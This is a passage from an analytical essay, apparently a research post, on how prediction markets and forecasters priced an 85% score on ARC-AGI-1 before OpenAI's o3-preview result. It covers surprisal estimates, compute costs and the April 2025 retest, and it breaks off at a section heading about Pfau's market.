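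Greenblatt thought his predictions looked reasonable and perhaps a bit underconfident about AI progress. He was right about the direction of progress. He had written that it had not stalled, that scale would solve ARC-AGI as it had solved other benchmarks, and that the leading commercial models would raise scores over the next few years. But none of his five forecasts gave a date for 85%, and he admitted that such a high score came sooner than he expected, because he had not foreseen OpenAI working on ARC-AGI specifically.

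### What Patel expected

Patel argued in June 2024 that ARC-AGI might soon be solved, but he gave no probability and described himself as playing devil's advocate. He had asked researchers who were optimistic about language models why the models did so badly on the puzzles, and found their explanations somewhat contrived. A few nights before the interview, he had shown a puzzle to friends who worked in machine learning. They were sure a language model could solve it, but ChatGPT failed when they gave it a screenshot.

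Patel suggested that models trained on images and text together from the start, which were just arriving, might handle spatial puzzles much better within a year. Chollet replied that the grids were small enough for a model to read as text, and that the real difficulty was the puzzles' novelty. Greenblatt's experience gives both of them some support. GPT-4o saw the grids poorly, as Patel suspected, but it still needed thousands of attempts when given text descriptions of them.

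Patel's other argument has held up better. He explained that on a coding benchmark, a model may first solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, then once in a hundred, then once in ten. Its ordinary score barely changes during most of this improvement, then rises sharply. A model can therefore be getting close to solving a benchmark while its score is still low.

Greenblatt's result, published days later, suggested that GPT-4o was in this position. It solved 9% of the public puzzles when asked directly, but about half of a sample of them when it could make thousands of attempts with better prompts. So for many puzzles, GPT-4o could write the right program but rarely did. Reinforcement learning makes a model's rare successes more common, so this was a reason to expect a sudden jump in scores if a laboratory applied it. Few people seem to have said so publicly at the time.

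Patel ended the interview unsure. He could imagine someone inventing a new algorithm with explicit program search, or getting the answers out of existing models with an awkward but valid method that would become unnecessary as the models improved. Greenblatt's program fits the second description well.

### Who put money on it?

No formal bet on ARC-AGI between named people seems to have been published before o3. Formal bets on AI had broader terms. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024), published ten days after the o3 announcement, set out a bet on tasks such as writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage had recently left OpenAI after six years there.

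Greenblatt bet only mana (Ṁ), Manifold's play currency, and mentioned losing some because o3 came sooner than he expected. He had also opened a market on when a system would reach 85% with running costs of no more than about $10,000. Manifold settled its end-of-2024 option as NO because o3 had cost far more to run when it scored 87.5%.

On Pfau's Manifold market about reaching 85% on the private set by the end of 2025, one trader publicly offered to buy Ṁ50,000 of YES shares at 75%. This was the closest thing to a personal bet. Other purchases in the same discussion were for Ṁ50. A sceptic could have taken the whole offer by staking about Ṁ16,700 on NO, and would have won Ṁ50,000 if no system reached the threshold in time.

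The offer apparently dates from mid-2024, when the best score was still in the thirties. When asked why they expected 85%, a user called mckiev, who seems to have made the offer, replied "Vibes based for the most part" and gave three reasons: the puzzles seemed easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and beating the benchmark had become prestigious. Other traders must have taken the offer, or its owner withdrawn it, by 16 December 2024, when the price stood at 49%, because a standing offer to buy at 75% would have kept the price from falling that far.

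Similar offers appeared after ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. On Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark*, a trader offered Ṁ10,000 on NO at 80%, in effect betting at four to one that AI would catch up with people on the new puzzles that year. The trader soon became less confident and asked for better odds, moving the order to 90%. Another trader replied to a user called Bayesian, offering to bet at around even odds that no system would reach a score of 50% by the end of the year.

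Manifold ran a market on that question, *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*, where a sceptic offered Ṁ5,000 on NO at 50% and then another Ṁ5,000 to Bayesian and a user called bens. The sceptic had solved several of the harder public puzzles in under five minutes each, but thought ARC Prize had removed the ones AI found easy. These offers were closer to personal bets than most market trades are, because they had a named opponent, a stake and a deadline.

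## What did prediction markets and forecasting platforms say before o3?

More than two hundred people made forecasts about ARC-AGI-1 on public websites in the second half of 2024. Most of the forecasts that imply a date put an 85% score between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. That is a year or more after o3 was announced, but far earlier than the 2030s, when a straight line through past scores would have reached 85%. The record is patchy, because only one Manifold price can be firmly dated to shortly before the announcement, and the two Metaculus questions had at most ten forecasters between them.

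### The market with the most traders

By 16 December 2024, four days before OpenAI presented o3, 202 people had traded about Ṁ370,000 on Pfau's Manifold market. They were betting on whether any system would score at least 85% on the private set by the end of 2025, and the price was 49%.

The private test excluded commercial models, so this was a forecast about small, offline systems. But one trader pointed out that commercial models could still contribute to a winning entry through distillation, in which a team trains a small model on a large model's answers.

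A trader who gave this event a 49% chance should have given at least the same chance to an easier one, a score of 85% by any system at any price, because a large laboratory could copy whatever the contestants published and run it on far more hardware. So if the traders were consistent, they thought something like the o3 result was at least 49% likely by the end of 2025. The market price doesn't set an upper limit on that probability or show how much of it they would have assigned to December 2024.

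### Prices without a reliable date

Pfau also ran a version of the market for 2024. The only remaining record of its price seems to be a list of related questions beside Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* The list shows 4% for a question, probably Pfau's, on whether someone would claim the prize in 2024.

The stored copy of that page is dated 23 February 2025, when nobody had any reason to trade on 2024. In the page's main market, the price of a win before 2025 was also still 7%. Most of the prices were very different in the next stored copy, dated 12 March.

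| Event | Copy dated 23 February 2025 | Copy dated 12 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize claimed in 2024 | 4% | not listed |
| Pfau's market, by the end of 2025 | 57% | 29% |
| Prize claimed before January 2026 | 53% | 12% |
| Prize claimed by the end of 2026 | 68% | 50% |
| Prize claimed before 2027 | 78% | 45% |
| Prize claimed before 2030 | 83% | 79% |
| Prize claimed by a language model | 41% | 55% |

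The prices in the February copy probably date from late 2024. A fall from 53% to 12% in 17 days would have required dramatic news, and ARC Prize did not release ARC-AGI-2 until 24 March.

It is harder to tell whether these prices come from before or after o3. The 4% fits a date before 10 November, when the contest closed without a grand prize winner, but small markets can leave a few percent on a ruled-out outcome for months. Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, apparently the same year market under a new title, still had 3% on 2023–2024 after ARC-AGI-2 came out. The 57% for Pfau's market could be an autumn price that later fell to 49%, or the price after o3 had pushed it up.

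The prices in the February copy do not match, whatever their date. The year market's options imply a 58% chance of a win before 2027 (7% before 2025 plus 51% in 2025 or 2026), while two other markets priced what sounds like the same event at 68% and 78%. If those two markets had the same criteria, a trader could have bought a YES share in the first for 0.68 and a NO share in the second for 0.22, paying 0.90 in total for a guaranteed payout of 1.

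Nobody had closed that gap, perhaps because there was little incentive. Even a small purchase moves the price in a small market, so the profit might have been a few mana, and the stake could have been tied up for two years. Only 22 people had traded in the year market, and their trades totaled Ṁ1,058, slightly more than the Ṁ1,000 that Manifold offers every new user.

Some of the wording also changed later. The creator of Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* set it to close on 31 December 2024 so that people would have to predict a year ahead. Its text now requires 85% on ARC-AGI-2, which did not exist in 2024. Anyone who bought at 53% that year was almost certainly forecasting something easier than what the text now describes.

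### Would a language model win?

Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by an LLM?* was the market that came closest to testing Chollet's claim that language models would not solve the benchmark just by getting bigger. It referred traders to Chollet's interview with Patel. To count, the winner had to be the kind of model that sceptics such as Chollet had in mind, and it could not use substantial extra computation such as tree search, which explores many branching lines of reasoning.

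In the comments, a trader asked about a model that used something like tree search during training but answered in the usual way. Some people were speculating that OpenAI was building such a model, called Q*. The market's creator replied that any training method was acceptable as long as the model answered in the usual way, and that it could write out a chain of thought first. So at least one trader had considered a design much like the one OpenAI staff later described for o3.

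If the 41% price dates from before o3, traders took this possibility seriously, since 41% is about half the 83% chance they gave to anyone winning before 2030. But the comparison is loose because the language-model market had no deadline, and only 31 people had traded in it even by December 2025.

### A missing price and the lack of real money

Greenblatt's Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, had terms much closer to what o3 did. It allowed commercial models and used the date someone first reported a result, even if a formal submission came much later. Greenblatt planned to apply a limit roughly in line with ARC-AGI-Pub's $10,000, but said it was unclear how to do so for a private model with no known price. He also said he would exclude solutions that seemed heavily overfitted.

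The market seems to have opened by about July 2024, and one of its options was a result before 1 January 2025. That option's price in early December would be better evidence of what people expected than any of the prices above, but no copy of the market from before o3 seems to survive. The earliest known copy dates from June 2025, when the market had 65 traders and that option had already settled as NO.

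People sometimes trade carelessly. In a comment from around the time of the o3 announcement, one trader complained of losing mana by acting on the news before reading the fine print, which included the cost limit.

Prices are also missing for a larger market, "Which of these scores will be achieved during the 2024 competition?", which drew 90 traders and about Ṁ142,000 in trades. Accrue's *The Not Too Distant Future* lists it among one Manifold user's markets.

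Nobody seems to have traded real money on ARC-AGI-1 before o3. No questions about it have turned up on Polymarket or Kalshi, the best-known real-money prediction markets. Real-money trading began with the benchmark's second version. Struct, a site with data on prediction markets, lists a 2025 market on an 85% score on ARC-AGI-2 with 326 traders and $135,000 in trades. No known play-money market on ARC-AGI-1 had that many traders before o3. It is unclear whether any survey of experts asked about ARC-AGI-1.

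### Ten forecasters on Metaculus

The clearest forecast of a date comes from the Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, which opened on 24 July 2024. The title refers to Chollet's corpus but doesn't specify a set of puzzles or a cost limit. Judging by the title alone, a commercial model could qualify however much it cost to run.

Four people answered the Metaculus question. Their combined median was 8 July 2026, with a lower quartile of 27 June 2025 and an upper quartile of 5 March 2028. They almost certainly made these forecasts before o3 was announced, because Metaculus settled the question only two days after the announcement, on 22 December, and a mid-2026 median would have made little sense once people had seen the result.

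Only four people answered, partly because the question appeared in a user-run section of the site, David Mathers' Community, rather than on the main list. With so few forecasters, one person changing their mind could move the median by months.

Metaculus opened the question *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* on 1 October 2024. A copy dated 22 February 2025 shows six forecasters, a median of February 2026, and quartiles of June 2025 and January 2027. Those six could have answered before or after the o3 announcement, because the question stayed open. It was still open in November 2025, with 19 forecasters.

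The meaning of their median depends heavily on when they answered. If they answered in October, they expected the benchmark to be solved a few months sooner than the four forecasters on the earlier question did. If they answered in January, they had already seen a model pass 85%, so their dates may depend mostly on what they thought Metaculus would require.

Their combined forecast also put 8.1% on dates before October 2024, even though those dates had passed when the question opened and no AI had reached 85% by then. Perhaps the forecasters drew rough curves and did not trim the early dates. The misplaced 8.1% is a reason not to read much into the exact month of the median.

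### Forecasting the winner of the 2024 contest

Volunteers on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, answered a narrower question, *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2024), about the score of the contest's first-prize winner. The question opened on 14 June, three days after the launch, and repeated the claim that people easily score 85%, which ARC Prize had just corrected. Over five months, 45 people made 370 forecasts. The final crowd forecast is below.

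| Winning score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | 0% |
| 40% to just under 55% | 2% |
| 55% to just under 70% | 94% |
| 70% to just under 85% | 3% |
| 85% or higher | 1% |

The ARChitects won with 53.5%, an outcome the crowd had given only a 2% chance. The mistake probably had little to do with AI. The forecasters seem to have assumed that MindsAI, which led the leaderboard with 55.5%, would win. Their forecast was close to the best score, but MindsAI was not eligible to win.

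The 1% probability given to a score of 85% or higher is also limited evidence of what the crowd thought AI could do, because it was the forecast at the close of the contest, when the scores were mostly known and hardly anyone could still have expected a jump of 30 points. A June forecast would be far more useful.

Forecasters had done better on a similar question in 2020. The Metaculus user isinlor (2020) opened *Will early 2020 AI solve at least 20% of previously unseen IQ-test like tasks?* that March. The title does not name ARC, but the question probably referred to the first Kaggle contest, which icecuber won with about 20%. The 92 forecasters ended at 99%, and the question resolved YES in May. If they too could watch a leaderboard, that confidence took little skill.

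### Did news move the prices?

Between June and December 2024, the best private score rose from 34% to 55.5%, but the few remaining records suggest that the price of Pfau's market fell.

The earliest evidence of the price is the Ṁ50,000 offer, apparently from mid-2024, which implies a price of about 75% or above while the offer was open. A trader later bought at 54%, and by 16 December the price had fallen to 49%.

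The high price in mid-2024 may have largely reflected one person's opinion. The offer equaled more than an eighth of all trading in the market up to mid-December. Some of the trading on the other side had little to do with the benchmark. One commenter urged people to bet against a user called SG, saying that this was a guaranteed way to win mana and that top traders already did it.

Only one piece of research is visibly linked to trades. In November 2024, a paper on test-time training reported 53% on the public evaluation set with a model of only 8 billion parameters, and 61.9%, about the average human score, when the approach was combined with methods that generate programs. A trader who had bought Ṁ50 of YES shares posted the paper in the discussion of Pfau's market, and the purchase at 54%, also for Ṁ50, came with a description of the technique. The paper clearly encouraged at least one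 trader, but purchases that small could hardly have moved a market of this size, and the price was lower by mid-December.

The end of the contest could explain some of the fall. Traders learned that after five months of work, and with a million-dollar prize on offer, the best entry was still almost 30 points short. They may also have worried that contestants would move on to different puzzles. One trader hoped ARC Prize had warned people that it might switch to a harder set. Pfau's criteria would have stayed the same, but a system could meet them only if somebody was still running programs on the old private set.

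But when ARC Prize announced the winners in early December, it also said that at least seven well-funded startups had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI and that several large corporate laboratories had begun internal projects. It was now public knowledge that companies with far more computing power than the contestants were trying to solve the benchmark. This news should have mattered most for Greenblatt's market, where commercial models could qualify. The price on Pfau's market was still only 49% about ten days later.

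The published scores did not foreshadow o3's result. On 18 December, two days before OpenAI presented o3, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) still listed Jeremy Berman's 53.6% as the best verified result.

### How much can so few forecasters show?

The forecasts on the two platforms seem inconsistent. The four Metaculus forecasters put 25% on dates before late June 2025 and 50% on dates before early July 2026. If they spread the probability evenly between those dates, they gave about a 37% chance of a score of 85% by the end of 2025. Pfau's traders gave a 49% chance of the same score by the same deadline under much stricter conditions, which should not have raised the probability.

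The two groups' forecasts may differ because they were made at different times. The Metaculus question opened in July, and its forecasters may never have returned to it after scores began to climb. But the gap could just as easily come from the small number of participants. The 202 traders' opinions also weren't fully independent, since they read the same announcements and could see the current price before they traded.

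Few people were paying attention. The Good Judgment Open question drew 45 forecasters, against an average of 187 for the site's older questions, though the site rates those 45 as better than its average forecaster. On Manifold, researchers such as Pfau and Greenblatt created some of the main markets, but most of the traders who set the prices were anonymous.

Pfau's market is still fairly good evidence that people who followed ARC-AGI no longer expected it to last for many years. If they had believed the timeline suggested by the old trend, some of them could have profited easily by selling at 49%. The exact figure is less reliable, because Manifold prices for nominally the same event could differ by 20 points, which makes 49% hard to tell apart from 40% or 60%.

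## How surprising was the o3 result?

The o3 result was a moderate surprise compared with the forecasts people had written down, and a much bigger one compared with the scores of earlier models. The few dated forecasts from 2024 imply roughly a 10% to 25% chance of a score of 85% by the day OpenAI announced one. OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 18% of the semi-private puzzles in September, and o3 solved 87.5% of them in December.

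### The test of 20 December 2024

OpenAI presented o3 on the last day of a two-week series of product announcements. About 15 minutes before the broadcast, Willison (2024) wrote in *Live blog* that the main rumours were of GPT-4.5 or a model called o3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *o3, Oh My* that he had expected something like a price cut.

ARC Prize had already tested the model, and its staff joined OpenAI's Sam Altman and Mark Chen on the broadcast to present the scores. ARC Prize later named this version o3-preview, because OpenAI released a different model as o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the full results. OpenAI chose two levels of compute, with o3-preview making six attempts at each puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher. As Melanie Mitchell understood it, the system then submitted its most common answer.

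| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens used | Cost at $80 per million tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $8,880 | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 |

o3 took an average of 1.3 minutes per puzzle on the semi-private set in its cheaper configuration and 13.8 minutes in the more expensive one. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

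The costs are notional because nobody could buy o3-preview, and ARC Prize has priced the runs three times. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reported $6,677 for the cheaper run on the public set, or about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price in March 2025 and to o3-pro's price, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025. Its table still lists $66,772 for that public run, ten times the original figure. This is probably left over from the March price, so the table above uses $80 per million tokens instead.

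The token price matters because the leaderboard had a $10,000 cost limit. ARC Prize ranked the 75.7% score first, which was fair at $60 or $80 per million tokens. At the March price, the same run would have cost about $20,000, over the limit.

ARC Prize did not at first publish a cost for the expensive runs. Willison estimated about $1.15 million for the public set by multiplying the cheaper run's cost, $6,677, by 172, the ratio of compute between the two configurations. The token counts suggest about half that at the same price per token, because o3-preview used fewer tokens per attempt in the expensive public run than in the cheaper one.

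OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the puzzles had helped. OpenAI staff played down the training. In posts that Zvi collected, Rythm Garg called the puzzles "a tiny fraction" of the training data and denied any further tuning for ARC at the end. He also wrote that "the team wasn't thinking about arc when training o3". This seems hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's account, in which he was surprised because he had not foreseen OpenAI working on ARC-AGI specifically.

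The prompt for o3-preview was very simple. It was an instruction to find the common rule that turns an input grid into an output grid. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, verified the result, and he first thought "That's it?" when he saw the prompt. Greenblatt's prompt for GPT-4o, by comparison, was about 30,000 tokens long.

### How big was the jump?

How big the jump looks depends on the comparison. The table below gives the main candidates.

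| System | Public set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% |
| Greenblatt's program, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| Jeremy Berman's program, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not listed | 53.6% |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 91.5% | 87.5% |

ARC Prize compared o3-preview with OpenAI's earlier models, which it said had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then o1-preview added 13 points in a few months. A straight line through the GPT-4o and o1-preview scores would have reached about 30% by December. Even in its cheaper configuration, o3-preview scored around 45 points above that.

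This comparison makes the jump look bigger than it was, because ARC Prize had tested GPT-4o and o1-preview with little more than a basic prompt. Programs built around such models did much better. Berman's program had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 Python functions per puzzle, keep the ones that worked best on the examples, and produce variations on them. According to ARC Prize, Claude scored 14% on its own, so the program nearly quadrupled the score. A similar program built around o1-preview might have scored in the fifties, though nobody seems to have published such a result.

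The fairest comparison is therefore probably with Berman's 53.6%, the best verified score on the same 100 puzzles two days before the announcement. The cheaper configuration of o3-preview beat it by 22 points and the more expensive one by 34. That is still a very large improvement for one announcement. The best score in the offline contest had also risen by about 22 points, but over five months and with 1,430 teams competing.

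Mitchell argued in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), published the day after the announcement, that 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions. With that many puzzles, o3-preview's score of 87.5% is compatible with a long-run success rate of about 80% to 93%, so it does not firmly show that the model was above 85%. Luck cannot explain its lead over earlier systems, however. Its 91.5% on the public set, which has four times as many puzzles, is clearly above 85%, but developers and models had more opportunity to see those puzzles in advance.

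### The surprise in bits

The Metaculus question that opened in July 2024 allows the most direct calculation of surprise. Its four forecasters had a lower quartile of 27 June 2025, about six months after OpenAI announced its result on 20 December 2024. They had therefore given less than a 25% chance to a result that early, so the surprisal was at least 2 bits.

How far the surprisal exceeds 2 bits depends on how the forecasters spread the 25% over the preceding months. If they spread it evenly from the day the question opened, about 11% falls on dates up to 20 December, which gives a surprisal of 3.2 bits. They probably put less on the first few months than on the later ones, because the best score in July was still far below 85%, and that would make the surprisal higher. Refining the estimate further has little value with only four forecasters.

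Manifold had more forecasters and a price from just before the announcement, but no separate probability for December 2024. On 16 December, its traders gave a 49% chance that some system would score 85% on the private set by the end of 2025. Estimating a probability for the next two weeks from this figure requires an assumption about how the 49% was spread over the period.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that success is equally likely at every moment until it happens. If the rate is r per month, the chance that nobody has succeeded after t months is e^(−rt). With 12.5 months left and a 51% chance of no success, e^(−12.5r) = 0.51, so r is about 5.4% per month. The chance of success in the last half of December 2024 is then 1 − e^(−0.5r), or about 2.7%. That is a surprisal of 5.2 bits, which makes it slightly less likely than five heads in a row.

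The 5.2-bit figure is only a rough illustration, mainly because the market was on a stricter event, a score on the private set, where o3-preview could not run. The figure may therefore overstate the traders' surprise. But they may also have expected most of the progress to come late in 2025, near the end of the next contest. In that case, they would have given December 2024 a lower chance than a constant rate implies, and the result would have surprised them more.

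Starting the window four days before the event is also a problem, because a surprise as large as 5.2 bits mostly reflects how narrow the window is. Suppose the true rate was 5.4% per month and a trader estimated it exactly. That trader would have given 2.7% to every half-month, and so would have been surprised by 5.2 bits whenever the event happened.

Measuring from an earlier date better tests whether forecasters' general picture was wrong. If the same rate had applied since 24 July, when the Metaculus question opened, the chance of success by 20 December would have been about 23%, or 2.1 bits of surprise, which is close to the minimum from Metaculus. Two or three bits is the more reasonable summary. The result came early, but not so early that anyone with these forecasts should have concluded that their whole view of AI was mistaken.

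The o3 result was much more surprising for forecasters who had expected the benchmark to last into the 2030s and for anyone who had relied on Chollet and Knoop's statements.

o3 also reached a forecast score early on another benchmark, which suggests that the surprise was not limited to ARC-AGI. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and no model then solved more than 2% of them. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu gave a median forecast of 25% by the end of 2025, with an 80% chance that the score would fall between 14% and 60%. OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3, and Besiroglu wrote that it "arrives about a year ahead of my median expectations". This is better evidence than most comments made after the announcement, because he knew the benchmark well and had given a number and a date in advance.

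### What people said and did that day

In the report he wrote for ARC Prize, Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He thought o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on the benchmark, but added, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet", because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In the expensive configuration, it got 34 of the 400 public puzzles wrong.

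Zvi collected many of the other reactions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also spoke of a breakthrough and a "step function improvement". Praise from the company selling the model is weak evidence, but Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that o3's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was a milestone "that I thought was further away than December 2024". If someone inside OpenAI misjudged the date, outsiders working only from published scores could hardly have done much better.

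His colleague Noam Brown thought people were "overindexing" on the ARC-AGI result. He pointed out that Chollet and Knoop had always been clear that beating the benchmark would not imply AGI, though some people had assumed it would. Brown was more excited about FrontierMath.

Gary Marcus reacted to the news that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC puzzles: "Wow. This, if true, raises serious questions about yesterday's announcement." Zvi was unimpressed by this objection, since the previous best entries had used far more training material, most of it artificial. He thought o3 deserved credit for getting such a score from 300 puzzles and a one-line instruction.

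Mitchell called the scores "huge jumps in accuracy" and found o3's performance "quite amazing", but she had reservations about how the model achieved them. She had already been disappointed that the 2024 contest winners relied on extra training and thousands of candidate answers, and she thought o3's heavy use of compute also went against the purpose of the test. She wanted to know whether o3 could handle variations on the puzzles it solved. As a warning, she described a neural network that played the video game *Breakout* very well until researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels.

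Traders reacted too, but no price series from that day seems to remain, so how far any market moved is unknown. The only visible trade was on Greenblatt's Manifold market about reaching 85% on the public set for roughly $10,000. The trader who had overlooked the market's cost limit sold Ṁ477 of YES shares in the 2024 option and commented, "wow, 83% on public with high efficiency. So close".

Within the limit, o3-preview solved 82.8% of the 400 public puzzles, nine puzzles short of 85%. Anyone who followed this market and gave 2024 a low probability was narrowly right.

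### Was it less surprising than it looked?

Some of the shock at the o3 result came from forgetting how soon people already expected a solution. The median Metaculus forecast was July 2026, about a year and a half too late. The middle half of the forecasters' probability covered nearly three years, so they were very unsure of the date.

The contest results also suggested that a solution would come fairly soon, although the organisers could see this more easily than anyone else. In the o3 report, ARC Prize mentioned that a large ensemble of the contest's low-compute programs could score 81% on the private set, while the best single entry had scored 55.5%. ARC Prize did not explain how it had combined the programs. If it counted every puzzle that at least one program solved, the 81% overstates what a real combined system could do, because such a system would also have to choose which program's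 answer to use. Even so, small programs running on modest hardware had together solved most of the puzzles. This seems the strongest evidence that 85% was within reach in 2024, regardless of what OpenAI did.

Much of that progress came from test-time training, MindsAI's method of training a model further on each puzzle's examples. ARC Prize's *3 month update* (2024) noted that the leading techniques resembled the unpublished research at OpenAI, DeepMind and other large laboratories. Given that resemblance, a reader could have asked how well those laboratories would do with similar ideas, better models and far more compute.

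Sampling curves are a less convincing reason to have expected the result. Greenblatt's post and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had already shown that more compute would raise scores. But o3-preview gained only 11.8 points from going from six attempts to 1,024, which is about 7.4 doublings, or 1.6 points per doubling. GPT-4o had gained about 3 points per doubling. The surprising part was how high o3-preview scored with just six attempts, which nobody could have predicted from an older model's sampling curve.

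The curves help explain why the score passed 85% on that particular day. The line between o3-preview's two scores reaches 85% at more than $1,000 of compute per puzzle, or over $100,000 for the semi-private set. Few forecasters can have imagined a company spending that much on a puzzle test. With an ordinary budget, the headline score would have been 75.7%, still a record but below the threshold that people had been forecasting.

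Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher who studied the puzzles o3 failed, suggested another reason for the jump. He found that language models did much worse on larger grids, while people found large and small ones equally hard. When he tested o1-mini on enlarged versions of the puzzles, the number it solved dropped by 80%, although the solutions were the same. Most ARC puzzles contain between about 500 and 2,000 cells, and he thought o3 was the first model that could reliably read that many cells.

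If he is right, earlier models may have been able to work out many of the rules but failed because they lost track of the grid. Their scores would then have stayed low while their reasoning improved, and risen sharply once a model could read the puzzles. This fits Greenblatt's complaint that GPT-4o had trouble seeing the grids. The jump would then be a smaller advance in reasoning than the scores suggest. Knowing this would not have made the date much easier to forecast, because forecasters would still have had to guess when a model would be able to read the puzzles.

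OpenAI's progress also looked faster than it was. Jason Wei of OpenAI emphasised that only three months had passed between o1 and o3. But OpenAI had held back o1-preview for safety testing before releasing it in September, while it announced o3 before its safety testing had properly begun. Zvi estimated the real gap at four or five months. Forecasters outside the company could only see the announcements, so they saw no score between 18% and 75.7%.

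### The April 2025 retest

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025 and told ARC Prize that the released model was not the one from December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores for the new version, which can reason at low, medium or high effort.

| Version | Semi-private score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% |
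| Released o3, low effort | 41% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, high effort | no valid score |

At medium effort, the model returned answers for 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Excluding those seven, its score would have been about 57%. At high effort, it answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives about 30%, which is no better a measure of the model's ability.

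ARC Prize listed several differences that might explain the drop. OpenAI had used a different model, added the ability to read images and tuned the new version for chat and other products. It also did not offer the public as much compute as it had used in December. And it said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, although the public puzzles had probably reached it indirectly. (The April report describes o3-preview's training data as 75% of the whole ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but the December report and OpenAI's staff refer only to the training set.)

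Since all of these changed at once, we can't tell from the retest how much the 300 training puzzles contributed. Fewer attempts per puzzle probably account for only a small part of the drop. Judging by o3-preview's curve, going from six attempts to one would lower the score by about 4 points, while the full drop to the released model's best valid score is almost 23. But OpenAI may also have cut the reasoning within each attempt, which that curve does not measure.

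The retest does not invalidate the December result, which ARC Prize had verified, but it shows that the result was a poor guide to how the model released a few months later would score. The released o3 did about as well as Berman's program had done in December with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it needed no elaborate program around it. Its score was nearly three times that of o1-preview seven months earlier. This was still fast progress, though closer to the pace forecasters had expected than the December score of 87.5% was.

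Other companies had not caught up either. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* later compared reasoning models from every major laboratory and still recommended the released o3 to anyone who wanted the highest accuracy regardless of cost. So in December 2024 OpenAI had demonstrated something that no laboratory yet sold.

Traders on Greenblatt's Manifold market mostly took this as a delay. In a copy of the market page from June 2025, two months after the retest, they still gave a 91% chance that some system would reach 85% on the public set within the cost limit before 2026. By October, when the market had 66 traders, the price had fallen to 82%.

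## Did the o3 result count as solving ARC-AGI-1?

The o3 result counted as solving ARC-AGI-1 under some forecasting questions but not others, although nearly all of them used a threshold of 85%. Metaculus resolved one question as solved on the day of the announcement. In Greenblatt's market on Manifold, people who had bet against a 2024 result won. ARC Prize did not award its grand prize, because o3-preview could not have run in the contest.

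### Two Metaculus questions with almost the same title

The Metaculus question that opened in July 2024 asked by what year an AI would score at least 85% on Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Metaculus resolved it to 20 December 2024. The question's title did not exclude the 87.5% that o3 scored in its expensive configuration.

The four forecasters received a combined baseline score of 0.4, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over every allowed date. The score is probably this low because of the question's length. Metaculus appears to average scores over a question's planned life, and this one was due to stay open until the end of 2199, so five months of forecasts out of 175 years would have little effect on the average.

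The Metaculus question that opened in October 2024 asked when an AI system would score at least 85% on the same benchmark. It was still open in November 2025, eleven months after o3, and forecasters' expected date had moved later during the year. The median was February 2026 in the copy from February 2025. In October, a list beside isinlor's 2020 question showed 11 April 2026, with a lower quartile of 2 December 2025. By November, the median of the 19 forecasters was 18 June 2026.

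These forecasters evidently did not think o3 had met the criteria, but the title does not explain why. Perhaps the full text required the private set or a limit on compute, or perhaps nobody had resolved the question yet. Either way, someone who compared the two medians by title alone would treat them as forecasts of the same event, which Metaculus did not.

### The cost limit in Greenblatt's market

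At ARC Prize's latest prices, o3-preview's expensive run cost about 76 times the cost limit in Greenblatt's market. The cheaper run scored just under 85%. Greenblatt had been unsure how to price a private model, but this made no difference because the expensive run exceeded the limit at every price ARC Prize later tried.

Even so, the settlement was slow. Around March 2025, a trader on Manifold was still asking Greenblatt whether the 2024 option resolved NO, and it had resolved NO by June.

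In ARC Prize's own results for 2024, Chollet and colleagues list only o3's cheaper run among the ARC-AGI-Pub scores, so someone who read only that page could wrongly conclude that no system reached 85% that year.

### Pfau's market after the contest moved

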